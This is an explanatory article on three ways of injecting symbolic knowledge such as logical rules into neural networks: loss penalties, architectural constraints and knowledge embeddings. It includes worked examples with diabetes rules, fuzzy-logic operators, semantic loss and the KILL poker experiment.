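# Loss constraining, structure constraining and knowledge embedding: three ways to inject prior knowledge into neural predictors

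## What does it mean to inject prior knowledge into a neural network?

Symbolic knowledge injection methods give a neural network knowledge that people have already written down, such as a clinical guideline, a classification of products or a database of facts. An ordinary network has to learn such knowledge from its training examples. The methods belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, and fall into three families. Loss constraining penalises a network during training whenever its predictions break a rule. Structure constraining builds the rule into the network's architecture. Knowledge embedding turns the knowledge into arrays of numbers and feeds them to the network as input.

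Two rules about type 2 diabetes make a convenient example. Magnini (2026), in *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bologna, takes them from the public guidance of the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases:

- If a patient's glucose is at least 125 mg/dL and the patient's body mass index (BMI, a ratio of weight to height) is at least 30, then the patient is diabetic.
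- If glucose is at most 100 mg/dL and BMI is at most 25, then the patient is not diabetic.

The conditions of such a rule form its body, and the conclusion is its head. No patient can meet the conditions in both bodies, so the two rules never conflict. They also leave a wide range of cases uncovered. Neither rule applies to a patient with a glucose of 110, or with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 24, so a predictor must rely on the data alone.

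### Why examples alone give no assurance

A predictor is a function from an input to an output. Here the input is a list of measurements (glucose, BMI, age and so on) and the output is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the predictor favours "diabetic". A neural network computes this function with many small units, its neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function:

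y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

In the common feed-forward design, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to later ones. Everything the network learns from data is stored in the weights.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For one patient with a recorded answer t (1 for diabetic, 0 for not) and a prediction p, a usual choice is the cross-entropy, −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]. If the patient is diabetic, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training loss L is the average over all the examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

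w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

The constant α sets the size of the step. In practice the algorithm repeats this step many thousands of times on small batches of examples. The loss only has to be differentiable with respect to the weights, so that there is a slope to follow.

This procedure doesn't use the diabetes guidelines. The first guideline applies to every possible patient above its two thresholds, but the loss measures error only on the patients in the training file, so two networks that fit the file equally well can disagree about a new patient. If the file contains wrong diagnoses, a network with a lower loss may even break the guidelines more often. And because the loss is an average, a rare kind of case has little effect on it.

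A 2022 experiment that Magnini reports in the thesis shows how badly a network can do on rare cases. The network had to name the type of a five-card poker hand from the suits and ranks of the cards. After training on 25,010 hands, a plain network classified 96.2% of a million test hands correctly, averaged over 30 runs, but its accuracy on flushes was 0.2%. The rule for a flush is simple (all five suits are equal), but only 54 of the training hands were flushes, and by its ranks alone a flush looks like a hand with nothing in it. Magnini and colleagues then trained the same network with a penalty for breaking the rules of poker. Overall accuracy rose to 97.8%, but accuracy on flushes stayed at 0.2%, so adding a correct and complete rule to the training was evidently not enough to make the network follow it.

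### Knowledge in symbols

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), the most systematic survey of the field, adopts three conditions for calling a notation symbolic. The notation must have a set of symbols, a grammar that allows them to be combined without limit, and a meaning for each symbol and each permitted combination. The arrays of numbers inside a neural network usually fail the last two conditions, because designers fix an array's size in advance and a single entry often means nothing apart from its neighbours.

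Propositional logic is the simplest notation that qualifies. It combines statements that are each true or false using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Comparing one measurement with a fixed number gives such a statement. Magnini begins the diabetes rules with "for every patient x", but for any given patient they reduce to propositional logic.

First-order logic represents the parts of a statement, using names for individual things, variables that range over them, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". "Every patient with a diabetic parent needs a test" is one formula in first-order logic, but would take a separate formula for each pair of patient and parent in propositional logic. First-order logic also has function symbols, such as "the mother of", which can nest to any depth.

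Datalog lies between the two. A Datalog rule has a single head and a body of conditions joined by "and". It can contain variables but not function symbols. Some versions also allow "not" in the body.

Finally, a knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, for example (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). In a drawing of the graph, subjects and objects are points, and relations are labelled arrows between them. Many knowledge graphs come with an ontology, a formal description of the classes and which classes contain others, so the format suits hierarchies of diseases or products.

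Choosing among these notations means trading expressiveness against computing effort. A more expressive logic lets a person state the same knowledge more briefly, but it creates reasoning problems that take a computer far longer to solve or that no algorithm can solve in every case.

This trade limits recursive rules most. A recursive rule uses the predicate it defines. For example, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. A program applies this rule repeatedly, once for each link in the family line. A feed-forward network cannot do this, because a signal crosses each layer only once and the designer fixes the number of layers beforehand. Five stacked copies of the definition would cover family lines of at most five links. Many injection methods also begin by grounding a formula, which means writing it out with every concrete object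 in place of the variables. If the formula contains function symbols, grounding may never finish, because a function such as "mother of" can be applied to its own result indefinitely.

In *A domain-specific language for NeSy focussing on symbolic knowledge injection*, Matteini, Ciatto and colleagues list some ways around the difficulty, most of which limit the depth of the expansion or ground the rules in batches. Ciatto and colleagues judge that encoding recursion in a loop-free network causes a severe loss of information. Magnini avoids the issue by using Datalog with negation but without recursion.

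### Two meanings of "injected"

Ciatto and colleagues' survey deliberately defines injection loosely, as any algorithm that changes how a predictor arrives at its outputs so that "predictions are either computed as a function of, or made consistent with" a given body of symbolic knowledge. These two alternatives provide quite different assurances.

Suppose a network computes p = f(x, k), where x holds the patient's measurements and k is a numerical version of the guidelines. Its predictions are then a function of the knowledge, which satisfies the definition. But training can shrink the weights on k until k makes almost no difference, or produce a dependence on k that contradicts the guidelines. The network could still return "not diabetic" for a patient with a glucose of 180 and a BMI of 35. Consistency requires the prediction to agree with a rule wherever that rule applies. Knowledge embedding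 by itself ensures only that predictions depend on k, while loss constraining and structure constraining are meant to make them consistent with the rules.

Injection methods vary in how strictly they enforce consistency with prior knowledge. The survey's notion of consistency is open enough to include a predictor that only keeps violations to a minimum. Injection therefore covers both hard constraints, which no output can break, and soft constraints, which training encourages the network to satisfy but which it can still break. How often a given network complies has to be measured.

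Two further requirements follow from the definition. The knowledge must be in a formal language rather than free text, because a program has to process it. It must also concern the same question and the same inputs as the predictor. For example, a network that never receives a glucose reading can't directly use the diabetes rules. The survey also covers what it calls expert knowledge, such as the formulas of physics, but people have to turn this knowledge into data before it can be injected.

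### From a formula to a trained network

Magnini describes a common sequence of steps in which one parses the formula, fuzzifies it, injects the result and trains the network. Parsing is routine, and for the first diabetes rule a program turns the text into a tree with "if … then" at the top. One branch holds the prediction "diabetic", and the other holds an "and" that joins the two comparisons.

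Fuzzification makes logical rules usable with gradient descent. In ordinary logic "this patient is diabetic" is either true or false, but the network returns a number such as 0.7. Rounding 0.7 up to "true" would let ordinary logic apply, but training would fail because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes a rounded answer, so the slope is zero. Fuzzification instead allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" with arithmetic functions that take and return these degrees. For a patient who fully meets the body of the first rule, a prediction of 0.7 makes the rule true to degree 0.7 under the usual choices of function, so the violation is 0.3. Raising the prediction to 0.8 cuts the violation to 0.2, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

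The fuzzy formula is not quite the same as the original, because fuzzy logic does not keep all the properties of classical logic, as Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) point out in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*. For example, "The patient is diabetic or is not" is always true in classical logic. But if "or" means the larger of two degrees of truth, the statement is only half true for a patient who is diabetic to degree 0.5. Some methods also soften comparisons, so that a glucose of 124 nearly meets a threshold of 125.

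The three families part at the injection step. In loss constraining, the degree of violation V joins the training loss, usually as a weighted sum:

L_total = L_data + λ · V

The weight λ sets how heavily breaking a rule is penalized relative to fitting the data poorly. The rest of the training process stays the same. After training, the rule is no longer used, and any effect it had remains only in the network's learned weights.

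In structure constraining, the fuzzy formula becomes part of the network. For the first diabetes rule, a designer could create one neuron for each comparison and a third for the "and", then connect the third to the output for "diabetic". This small module can be the whole predictor, or the designer can join it to an ordinary network and train the two together. Either way, it runs at every prediction. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this as the family's advantage over penalties, because the knowledge is used in prediction as well as in training. However, training can weaken the connection between the module and the output unless the designer freezes it.

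Knowledge embedding produces arrays of numbers, such as vectors or matrices. Magnini still calls this fuzzification, although the output is not a degree of truth. In a typical case, each drug and disease in a knowledge graph gets its own vector, and the network receives the relevant vectors as input. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler, related approach, in which a program computes extra true-or-false inputs from the background knowledge. Its example is an input that is 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings and 0 otherwise. The diabetes equivalent would be an input that is 1 when glucose is at least 125 and BMI is at least 30. The network is then given the body of the rule and has to learn the head from the data.

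### Names and numbers

Different papers use different terms for the same three methods. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (2025), a paper on how people might teach artificial agents, uses its own set of terms.

| Source | Loss constraining | Structure constraining | Knowledge embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciatto and colleagues | guided learning, or constraining | predictor structuring | knowledge embedding |
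| Scaraggi and colleagues | loss constraining | structural constraining | embedding |
| Dash and colleagues | change to the loss function | change to the model | change to the input data |
| *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* | loss-based | structure-based | embedding-based |
| *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* | symbolic regularization | model-based | – |

The rows do not match perfectly. Dash and colleagues count changes to a model's parameters, such as its initial weights, as changes to the model, and they count hand-made features that few people would call embeddings as changes to the input.

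*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) divides the field differently. It groups a loss term and a logical circuit attached on top of the network as "soft encoding", since both act through learning, and contrasts them with "strong encoding". It also notes that designers often build in knowledge without meaning to. For example, most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Two classes can then never both score above one half, so the rule "at most one class" is built into the network before it sees any data.

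The best source on the size of the field is still the 2024 survey by Ciatto and colleagues, which found 117 injection methods, nearly all of them for neural networks. The earliest dates from 1986, and most are from after 2010. They took the first two pages of results for each query on five search engines and then followed up the bibliographies of earlier reviews, so the 117 methods are a large sample rather than a complete list. They suspect that they missed work published under unfamiliar names.

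Knowledge graphs are the most common input, used by 55 of the 117 methods, but most of these methods complete or query the graph itself, and fewer help a network with an ordinary task such as diagnosis. The survey found public experiment code for 49 methods, a reusable library for 11, and no runnable code for the other 57.

| Families used | Methods |
|---|---|
| Loss constraining only | 22 |
| Structure constraining only | 24 |
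| Knowledge embedding only | 18 |
| Loss constraining and knowledge embedding | 32 |
| Loss constraining and structure constraining | 20 |
| Structure constraining and knowledge embedding | 1 |

Loss constraining appears in 74 methods, knowledge embedding in 51 and structure constraining in 45. Nearly half of the methods, 53, combine two families. Dash and colleagues had expected such overlap in 2021, when they called their own three-way division a matter of "ease of exposition".

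Sources also classify the same method differently. The 2024 survey places Logic Tensor Networks, which reads first-order formulas as differentiable functions, under structure constraining alone. Matteini and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, assign it to both structure and loss constraining, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* lists it with the penalty methods. Similarly, the survey places KENN, which adds a layer of rule-based corrections after a classifier, under structure constraining, while the later paper places it under guided learning. A comparison between families therefore has to look at what each method does to the loss, the wiring and the input.

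## How does a penalty in the training loss push a network towards a rule?

Loss constraining trains a network to minimize L_data + λ · V, where L_data is the data loss, V measures how much the network's outputs violate the rule, and λ is the weight on V. Gradient descent follows the slope of the whole sum, so each step is a compromise between matching the recorded answers and satisfying the rule. The outcome depends on the formula for V, the value of λ, and the inputs on which V is computed.

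### One patient, two penalties

A patient with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 33 exceeds both thresholds of the first diabetes rule, so the rule requires the answer "diabetic". If the network returns p = 0.3, a linear penalty is the fuzzy violation itself, 1 − p = 0.7, while a logarithmic penalty is −ln p ≈ 1.20.

Training depends on the slopes of these penalties, not their sizes. As p rises, the linear penalty falls at a constant rate of 1, while the logarithmic one falls at a rate of 1/p, which is 3.3 here. The weights change p through a score z, which the last neuron computes by adding up its inputs and then converts to a value between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This curve has slope p(1 − p), so it is almost flat at both ends. Multiplying this slope by each penalty's rate gives the upward push on the score, which is p(1 − p) under the linear penalty and 1 − p under the logarithmic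 one.

| Prediction p | Linear penalty | Push on the score | Logarithmic penalty | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

When a prediction breaks the rule with great confidence, the linear penalty gives almost no correction, while the logarithmic penalty gives nearly the largest correction it can. The logarithmic penalty is therefore the better choice if the rule is reliable. If the rule has real exceptions, however, this penalty pushes hardest against the network's correct predictions on the exceptions it has learned to recognise.

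### When the diagnosis contradicts the rule

Now suppose that the training file records this patient as not diabetic. The cross-entropy for that label is −ln(1 − p), which pulls p towards 0 while the penalty pulls it towards 1. With a logarithmic penalty the total is

−ln(1 − p) − λ ln p

and its slope is zero where 1/(1 − p) = λ/p, which gives p = λ/(1 + λ). With a linear penalty the total is −ln(1 − p) + λ(1 − p), and its slope is 1/(1 − p) − λ. Since 1/(1 − p) is never below 1, the slope never turns negative while λ is at most 1. The best prediction is then p = 0, as if there were no rule. Above that value the optimum is p = 1 − 1/λ.

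| λ | Best p, logarithmic penalty | Best p, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The penalty overrides the diagnosis, pushing p above one half, when λ is greater than 1 for the logarithmic penalty or 2 for the linear penalty. No finite λ brings p to 1, so the rule remains a soft constraint. These optima are for one patient in isolation, but a real network uses the same weights for every patient, so its final prediction also depends on the other training examples.

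The logarithmic penalty is the cross-entropy that the patient would incur with the label "diabetic", so adding it with weight λ is the same as adding λ extra copies of the patient with the label that the rule prescribes. If 8 of 10 identical patients are diagnosed with diabetes, the data alone give p = 0.8, and the penalty moves the optimum to (0.8 + λ)/(1 + λ), or 0.87 for λ = 0.5. If the recorded label already agrees with the rule, the patient counts 1 + λ times and the penalty adds no information beyond the label.

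### Degrees of truth for "and", "or" and "if"

A rule with several parts needs a formula for each connective. The usual choices come from three fuzzy logics, here with "if a then c" read as "not a, or c":

| Logic | a and b | a or b | if a then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · c |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

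"Not a" is 1 − a throughout. The operators all reproduce classical logic when every degree is 0 or 1. They also agree on the patient above, whose readings make the body fully true, so each gives the rule a truth of p. But their slopes differ considerably, and van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) found in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that this makes many popular operators unsuitable for gradient training.

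Gödel operators direct the whole correction at a single part of the formula. In "a and b", they push only the smaller degree, and a tiny change can switch the push to the other. On the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", gradient training with these operators reached the best solution from only 88.8% of random starting points. Łukasiewicz operators push all parts equally but have no slope over half of their range, so "a and b" gets no push when a + b is below 1, which is when correction is most needed. Product operators nearly always have a slope, but in "a and b" the push on a is proportional to b, so it is weak when both are low.

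Rules that begin with "for every" magnify these differences, because the program must combine the rule's truth over all n cases, like one long "and". The Łukasiewicz version has a nonzero slope for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which is one in 3.6 million for ten cases. The Gödel version corrects only the worst case, which may be a real exception, such as a raven painted red. Taking the logarithm of the product version turns it into a sum of terms ln x, each with its own slope of 1/x, as in the logarithmic penalty.

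### Lowering the body

In the diabetes rules, the body consists of measurements, such as a patient's glucose, which training cannot change. In many other rules, the network predicts the body as well as the head. Van Krieken and colleagues use the example "all ravens are black", where the network predicts from a picture whether an object is a raven and whether it is black. If it returns 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black", the rule is mostly false, and training can make it truer by lowering the first value or raising the second.

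| Logic | Truth of the rule | Push to raise "black" | Push to lower "raven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

With 0.7 for "raven" instead of 0.9, the Gödel push would switch entirely to lowering "raven". For the product version, van Krieken and colleagues show that training can move from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" to 0.3 and 1. This result is odd because "black" has risen to certainty on the basis of "raven", which the network now rates as unlikely.

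A network can reduce the penalty for breaking an if-then rule by raising its confidence in the head (the "then" part) or lowering its confidence in the body (the "if" part). Classical logic permits both corrections. With the rule "if it is a raven, it is black", lowering the body is often right because most things that are not black are not ravens. But a rule with a false body counts as true whatever its head, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A screening network could therefore satisfy "if the scan shows retinopathy, refer the patient" by ceasing to detect retinopathy.

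The imbalance is large in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST set of handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images, and used rules such as "if x and y are both sevens, then x and y are the same digit" for the rest. With product operators, 92% of the total push from the rules went into lowering the truth values of bodies (the "if" parts). Almost all of that push was correct, as nearly any such push would be, because a random pair of images is seldom a pair of sevens. The other 8% went into raising the truth values of heads (the "then" parts), and 72% of that was correct, compared with 10% for guessing.

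Pushing only on the head, as another version of the Gödel implication does (it equals 1 if a ≤ c, and c otherwise), does not solve the problem, because only 11% of its pushes were correct. The network trained with it reached 95.0% accuracy on test images, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on the labels alone. The product operators reached 96.5%, Gödel's max(1 − a, c) 95.3%, and Łukasiewicz's 94.9%. However, the product run had ten times the rule weight of the others, so its lead cannot be attributed to the operators alone. Van Krieken and colleagues also designed a family of "sigmoidal" implications, which flatten the slope where the rule already holds, so that the many irrelevant cases contribute less. For their largest gains they had to mix operators from different logics, which meant giving up some of the usual logical laws.

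### Logic Tensor Networks and DL2

Logic Tensor Networks apply these operators to first-order logic. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, represented each object as a vector of numbers and gave every formula a truth value between 0 and 1. A predicate such as "approved" is a neural network that takes a loan application's vector and returns a degree of truth. Labelled examples can also be written as formulas ("every application in this list is approved"), so training can consist entirely of raising the truth values of a set of formulas. The method involves both a special loss and a logical arrangement of networks, which helps to explain why surveys disagree about which family it belongs to.

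Its quantifiers are averages with an adjustable strictness r. For truth values u₁ to uₙ, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives them as

for every: 1 − [((1 − u₁)^r + … + (1 − uₙ)^r) / n]^(1/r)

there is: [(u₁^r + … + uₙ^r) / n]^(1/r)

Suppose a rule is fully true of two patients and true to degree 0.4 of a third. With r = 1, the truth value of "for every patient" is the plain average, 0.80. It falls to 0.65 with r = 2 and 0.50 with r = 6, and it approaches 0.4, the value for the worst case, as r grows further. A designer can therefore use r to set how much one bad case counts. A later account, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), recommends product operators for the connectives and adds a tiny constant ε to their definitions, because the plain versions can produce vanishing or exploding gradients.

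DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) starts from comparisons between numbers instead of degrees of truth. A true statement has the value 0, and a false one has a positive value with no upper limit. In the translation given in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. This translation has no separate formula for "if … then", so the program rewrites the rule as "not the body, or the head".

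For the patient with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 33, "glucose is below 125" misses by 15 and "BMI is below 30" misses by 3. Joining them with "or" multiplies the misses, giving 15 × 3 = 45. If the head requires p to be at least 0.5, a prediction of 0.3 misses by 0.2, and the penalty is 45 × 0.2 = 9. If the clinic had recorded glucose in mmol/L, where the numbers are 18 times smaller, the penalty would have been 0.5. A designer who applies DL2 literally to this rule therefore has to rescale the measurements first, or apply the head alone to patients who meet the body.

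The penalty and its slope also drop to zero as soon as p reaches 0.5, so the penalty stops pushing the prediction further from the boundary. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness of both DL2 and the fuzzy logics. Its alternative, QLL, uses a scale from minus to plus infinity on which everything up to 0 counts as true, so a rule that already holds can still become truer. For "and", QLL uses a softened maximum, (1/h) · ln(e^(ha) + e^(hb)), where a and b are the values of the two parts and h sets the hardness. With h = 1 and violations of 2 and 1, the worse part receives 73% of the push and the other 27%.

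Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no "and" on the real numbers can have all three of these properties: grouping makes no difference, "a and a" equals a, and every part always receives a push. Gödel's minimum lacks the third property. The product lacks the second (0.9 and 0.9 make 0.81), and so does QLL, though its "a and a" differs from a only by a constant.

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with QLL, DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, a logic for signals over time. They then used a program that tries to prove that a rule holds for every slightly altered version of a test image. One rule required the correct digit to keep the highest score. The program proved this for 46% of the images with QLL, 10% with DL2 and none with STL or the fuzzy logics, though all the networks classified between 96% and 98% of the original images correctly. Another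 rule, for pictures of dice, relied on two opposite faces never both being visible. The program proved it for 14.7% of the images with QLL, 10.6% with STL and between 2.9% and 5.9% with DL2 and the fuzzy logics, compared with 6.2% for a network trained without a penalty.

Results varied widely between repeated runs (the 46% has a standard deviation of 23 points), and Flinkow and colleagues, who designed QLL, describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. They also could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the operators. Still, the results weaken the standard advice to use product logic. *T-ILR* (2025) repeats that penalty methods work better with product logic, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also favours product-based operators. That advice is based on comparisons among fuzzy logics, and in the 2026 tests the product operators did no better than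 the other fuzzy operators.

### Semantic loss

Another defect of fuzzy penalties is that they depend on how the rule is written. Consider a network with three outputs, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule that exactly one of the three statements is true. One can write this rule in two ways that mean the same thing. One version lists the permitted cases (only the first, or only the second, or only the third), and with Łukasiewicz operators it is true to degree 0.1. The other version is "at least one is true, and no two are true together", which is fully true under the same operators, leaving no violation to correct.

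Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid the problem by treating the outputs as probabilities. Imagine deciding each statement by an independent draw, so that the first comes out true with probability 0.6, and so on. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule. Three results do:

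- only the first is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The total is 0.488, and the loss is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. In general, for a formula α and outputs p₁ to pₙ,

semantic loss = −ln Σ P(s), summed over every assignment s of true and false that satisfies α,

where P(s) is the product of pᵢ for each statement that is true in s and 1 − pᵢ for each that is false. Any two ways of writing α have the same satisfying assignments and hence the same loss.

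Xu and colleagues derive this formula from a list of requirements. The loss for a single statement must match the cross-entropy for the corresponding label. Losses for rules about separate outputs must add up, and a stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one. For formulas that cannot both be true, the values of e^(−loss) must add up as probabilities do. They prove that only the semantic loss meets all the requirements, apart from a constant factor. For the diabetes rule, it reduces to the logarithmic penalty, −ln p.

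In the example with three outputs, following the slope of the loss downhill raises the first output and lowers the other two. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer already has the highest output, and the rule doesn't indicate whether that answer is right.

The main obstacle is computing the sum, because n outputs have 2ⁿ possible assignments (about 17 million for 24 outputs) and no known method is efficient for every formula. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) classifies the problem as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

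Many useful rules allow a shortcut. For "exactly one", a program can go through the outputs in order and track only two numbers, the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. After the output 0.6, these are 0.4 and 0.6. After 0.3, they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After 0.2, the second number is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488, as before. The computation now grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

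A logical circuit generalises this procedure. Before training, a program compiles the formula into a network of "and" and "or" gates in which the inputs of an "and" never share a statement and at most one input of an "or" can be true at a time. Under these conditions, multiplication can replace every "and", and addition every "or". One pass through the circuit gives the probability, and a second gives the slopes. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For some formulas the circuit is still exponentially large, but repeated sub-problems often keep it manageable.

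Xu and colleagues tested the loss on a network that had to mark the edges of a shortest path on a 4-by-4 grid. The rule required the marked edges to form a path between two given points. Adding the penalty raised the share of predictions that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of entirely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. The share of individual edges labelled correctly fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%, because the penalty competes with the data loss. Ahmed and colleagues later added a term that favours concentrating probability on one valid answer over spreading it evenly across several, which raised the share of valid paths to 91.6%. Ruling out the remaining violations requires an output layer that cannot represent an invalid answer.

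### KILL and the missing flushes

A penalty need not appear as a separate term. KILL (Knowledge Injection via Lambda Layer), the method behind the poker experiment, adds a temporary layer after the network's last one. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *A view to a KILL*, define its output as

y × (1 + C)

where y holds the network's outputs, one for each class of hand, and C holds a cost between 0 and 1 for each class. The cost for "flush" is 0 if the five suits are equal and rises to 1 if they are not. A class whose rule the hand fails can therefore have its output doubled. This sounds like a reward, but inflating a wrong answer increases the error, and training reacts by pushing that answer down. After training the designer removes the layer and uses the original network.

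The rules of poker are exact, so the experiment tests the method without the complication of faulty knowledge. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. A breakdown by class shows where the extra layer helped:

| Class | Training hands | Accuracy without KILL | Accuracy with KILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,010 | 0.962 | 0.978 |
| Pair | 10,599 | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Two pairs | 1,206 | 0.867 | 0.914 |
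| Straight | 93 | 0.415 | 0.509 |
| Flush | 54 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Full house | 36 | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| Four of a kind | 6 | 0.186 | 0.190 |

Rarity alone cannot explain why the network fails on flushes, because full houses are rarer and it recognises most of them. Magnini and colleagues suggest that the network learns to rely on ranks because suits matter for only about 0.26% of the training hands. They also suspect that a rule enforced by a penalty has little effect on a class with few examples, and that this may hold for all penalty-based methods.

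The formulas suggest a more specific explanation, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. The network ends in a softmax layer, and the loss is a categorical cross-entropy, which depends on the output for the correct class. Because the rules are exact, the penalty for the correct class is always 0, so KILL leaves that output unchanged. If the loss used the outputs directly, the extra layer would have no effect on training. Accuracy did rise, so the loss probably rescales the outputs to add up to 1 again, though Magnini and colleagues do not specify this.

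Under that assumption, suppose a hand is a flush and the network's output for "flush" is y = 0.01. KILL doubles the outputs for the nine wrong classes, and rescaling turns y into y/(2 − y). The slope of the loss with respect to the score for "flush" is −(1 − y) without KILL and −(1 − y) · 2/(2 − y) with it.

| Output for the correct class | Slope without KILL | Slope with KILL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.995 |
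| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.18 |

KILL barely changes the correction where the network is badly wrong and nearly doubles it where the network is already right. This fits the results, in which the hands the network recognised some or most of the time (straights, full houses and two pairs) gained several points, and flushes, which it almost never recognised, gained nothing.

The layer also acts only on labelled hands, where the labels already agree with the rules. If a hand is labelled a flush, the cross-entropy pushes towards "flush" at nearly full strength, and the rule can only push in the same direction. With 54 flushes in the file and 32 hands in a batch, at least 13 of every 14 training steps contain no flush. Xu and colleagues observed much the same with the "exactly one" rule on fully labelled images. The network fitted the labels almost perfectly and the labels satisfied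 the rule, so the semantic loss was nearly always zero.

If this explanation is right, the limitation does not apply to penalties in general. A computer could generate a hundred thousand flushes, and a logarithmic penalty on each would push the network as strongly as a label does. When the rule is exact, this amounts to labelling new examples by machine.

### Choosing λ

Most designers try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on held-out data. For the same kind of loss, Xu and colleagues chose values that differed by up to a factor of 100: 0.005 for classifying images, 0.25 for predicting people's rankings of sushi and 0.5 for paths on a grid. Values of λ are even less comparable across different losses, as shown by the DL2 penalty, which can be 9 or 0.5 for the same patient.

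A program can also adjust λ during training. Flinkow and colleagues set it in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, so that neither loss dominates. Ahmed and colleagues raised it gradually while training a network to produce levels for the video game Super Mario Bros., with rules such as "if this tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below it must be the left side of a pipe". When they had used a large fixed λ, the network stopped drawing pipes, which satisfied every rule because the rules applied only to levels with pipes. It also sometimes placed all its pipes in the same positions. They then trained without the penalty until the levels looked sensible, and increased λ linearly after that. The share of valid levels almost doubled, and about 82% of the pipe tiles remained.

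Lagrange multipliers replace the choice of λ with a choice of how much violation to tolerate. The designer states the task as minimising L_data subject to V ≤ ε, and the program updates λ alongside the weights:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (V − ε))

Here β is a step size. While the violation exceeds the tolerance, λ grows and the rule gains influence. Once the violation falls below the tolerance, λ shrinks. For the patient whose diagnosis contradicts the rule, a designer might require p to be at least 0.9. By the formulas above, λ would have to reach 9 with the logarithmic penalty and 10 with the linear one, but the designer would not need to know these values in advance.

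The method has three weaknesses. If no setting of the weights can meet the tolerance, λ rises without limit and the data stop affecting the result. Neural networks also lack convexity, the mathematical property that would guarantee that the procedure finds the best compromise. Finally, V is usually an average over the training inputs, so a network can meet the tolerance and still break the rule on every input of a rare kind.

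### Inputs without labels

Computing a penalty requires only the input and the network's prediction, while the data loss also requires a recorded answer for each input. A hospital can compute the diabetes penalty for every patient with a glucose and a BMI reading, including patients with no diagnosis. Researchers usually compute L_data over the labelled examples and V over a much larger set, as van Krieken and colleagues did with the 99% of digits that had no labels. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes an extreme case in which researchers trained networks to detect objects without any labels, using only constraints on the output, some of them from equations of motion. Semantic loss can also make up for a shortage of labels, since the "exactly one class" constraint pushes the network to favour a single class for every unlabelled image.

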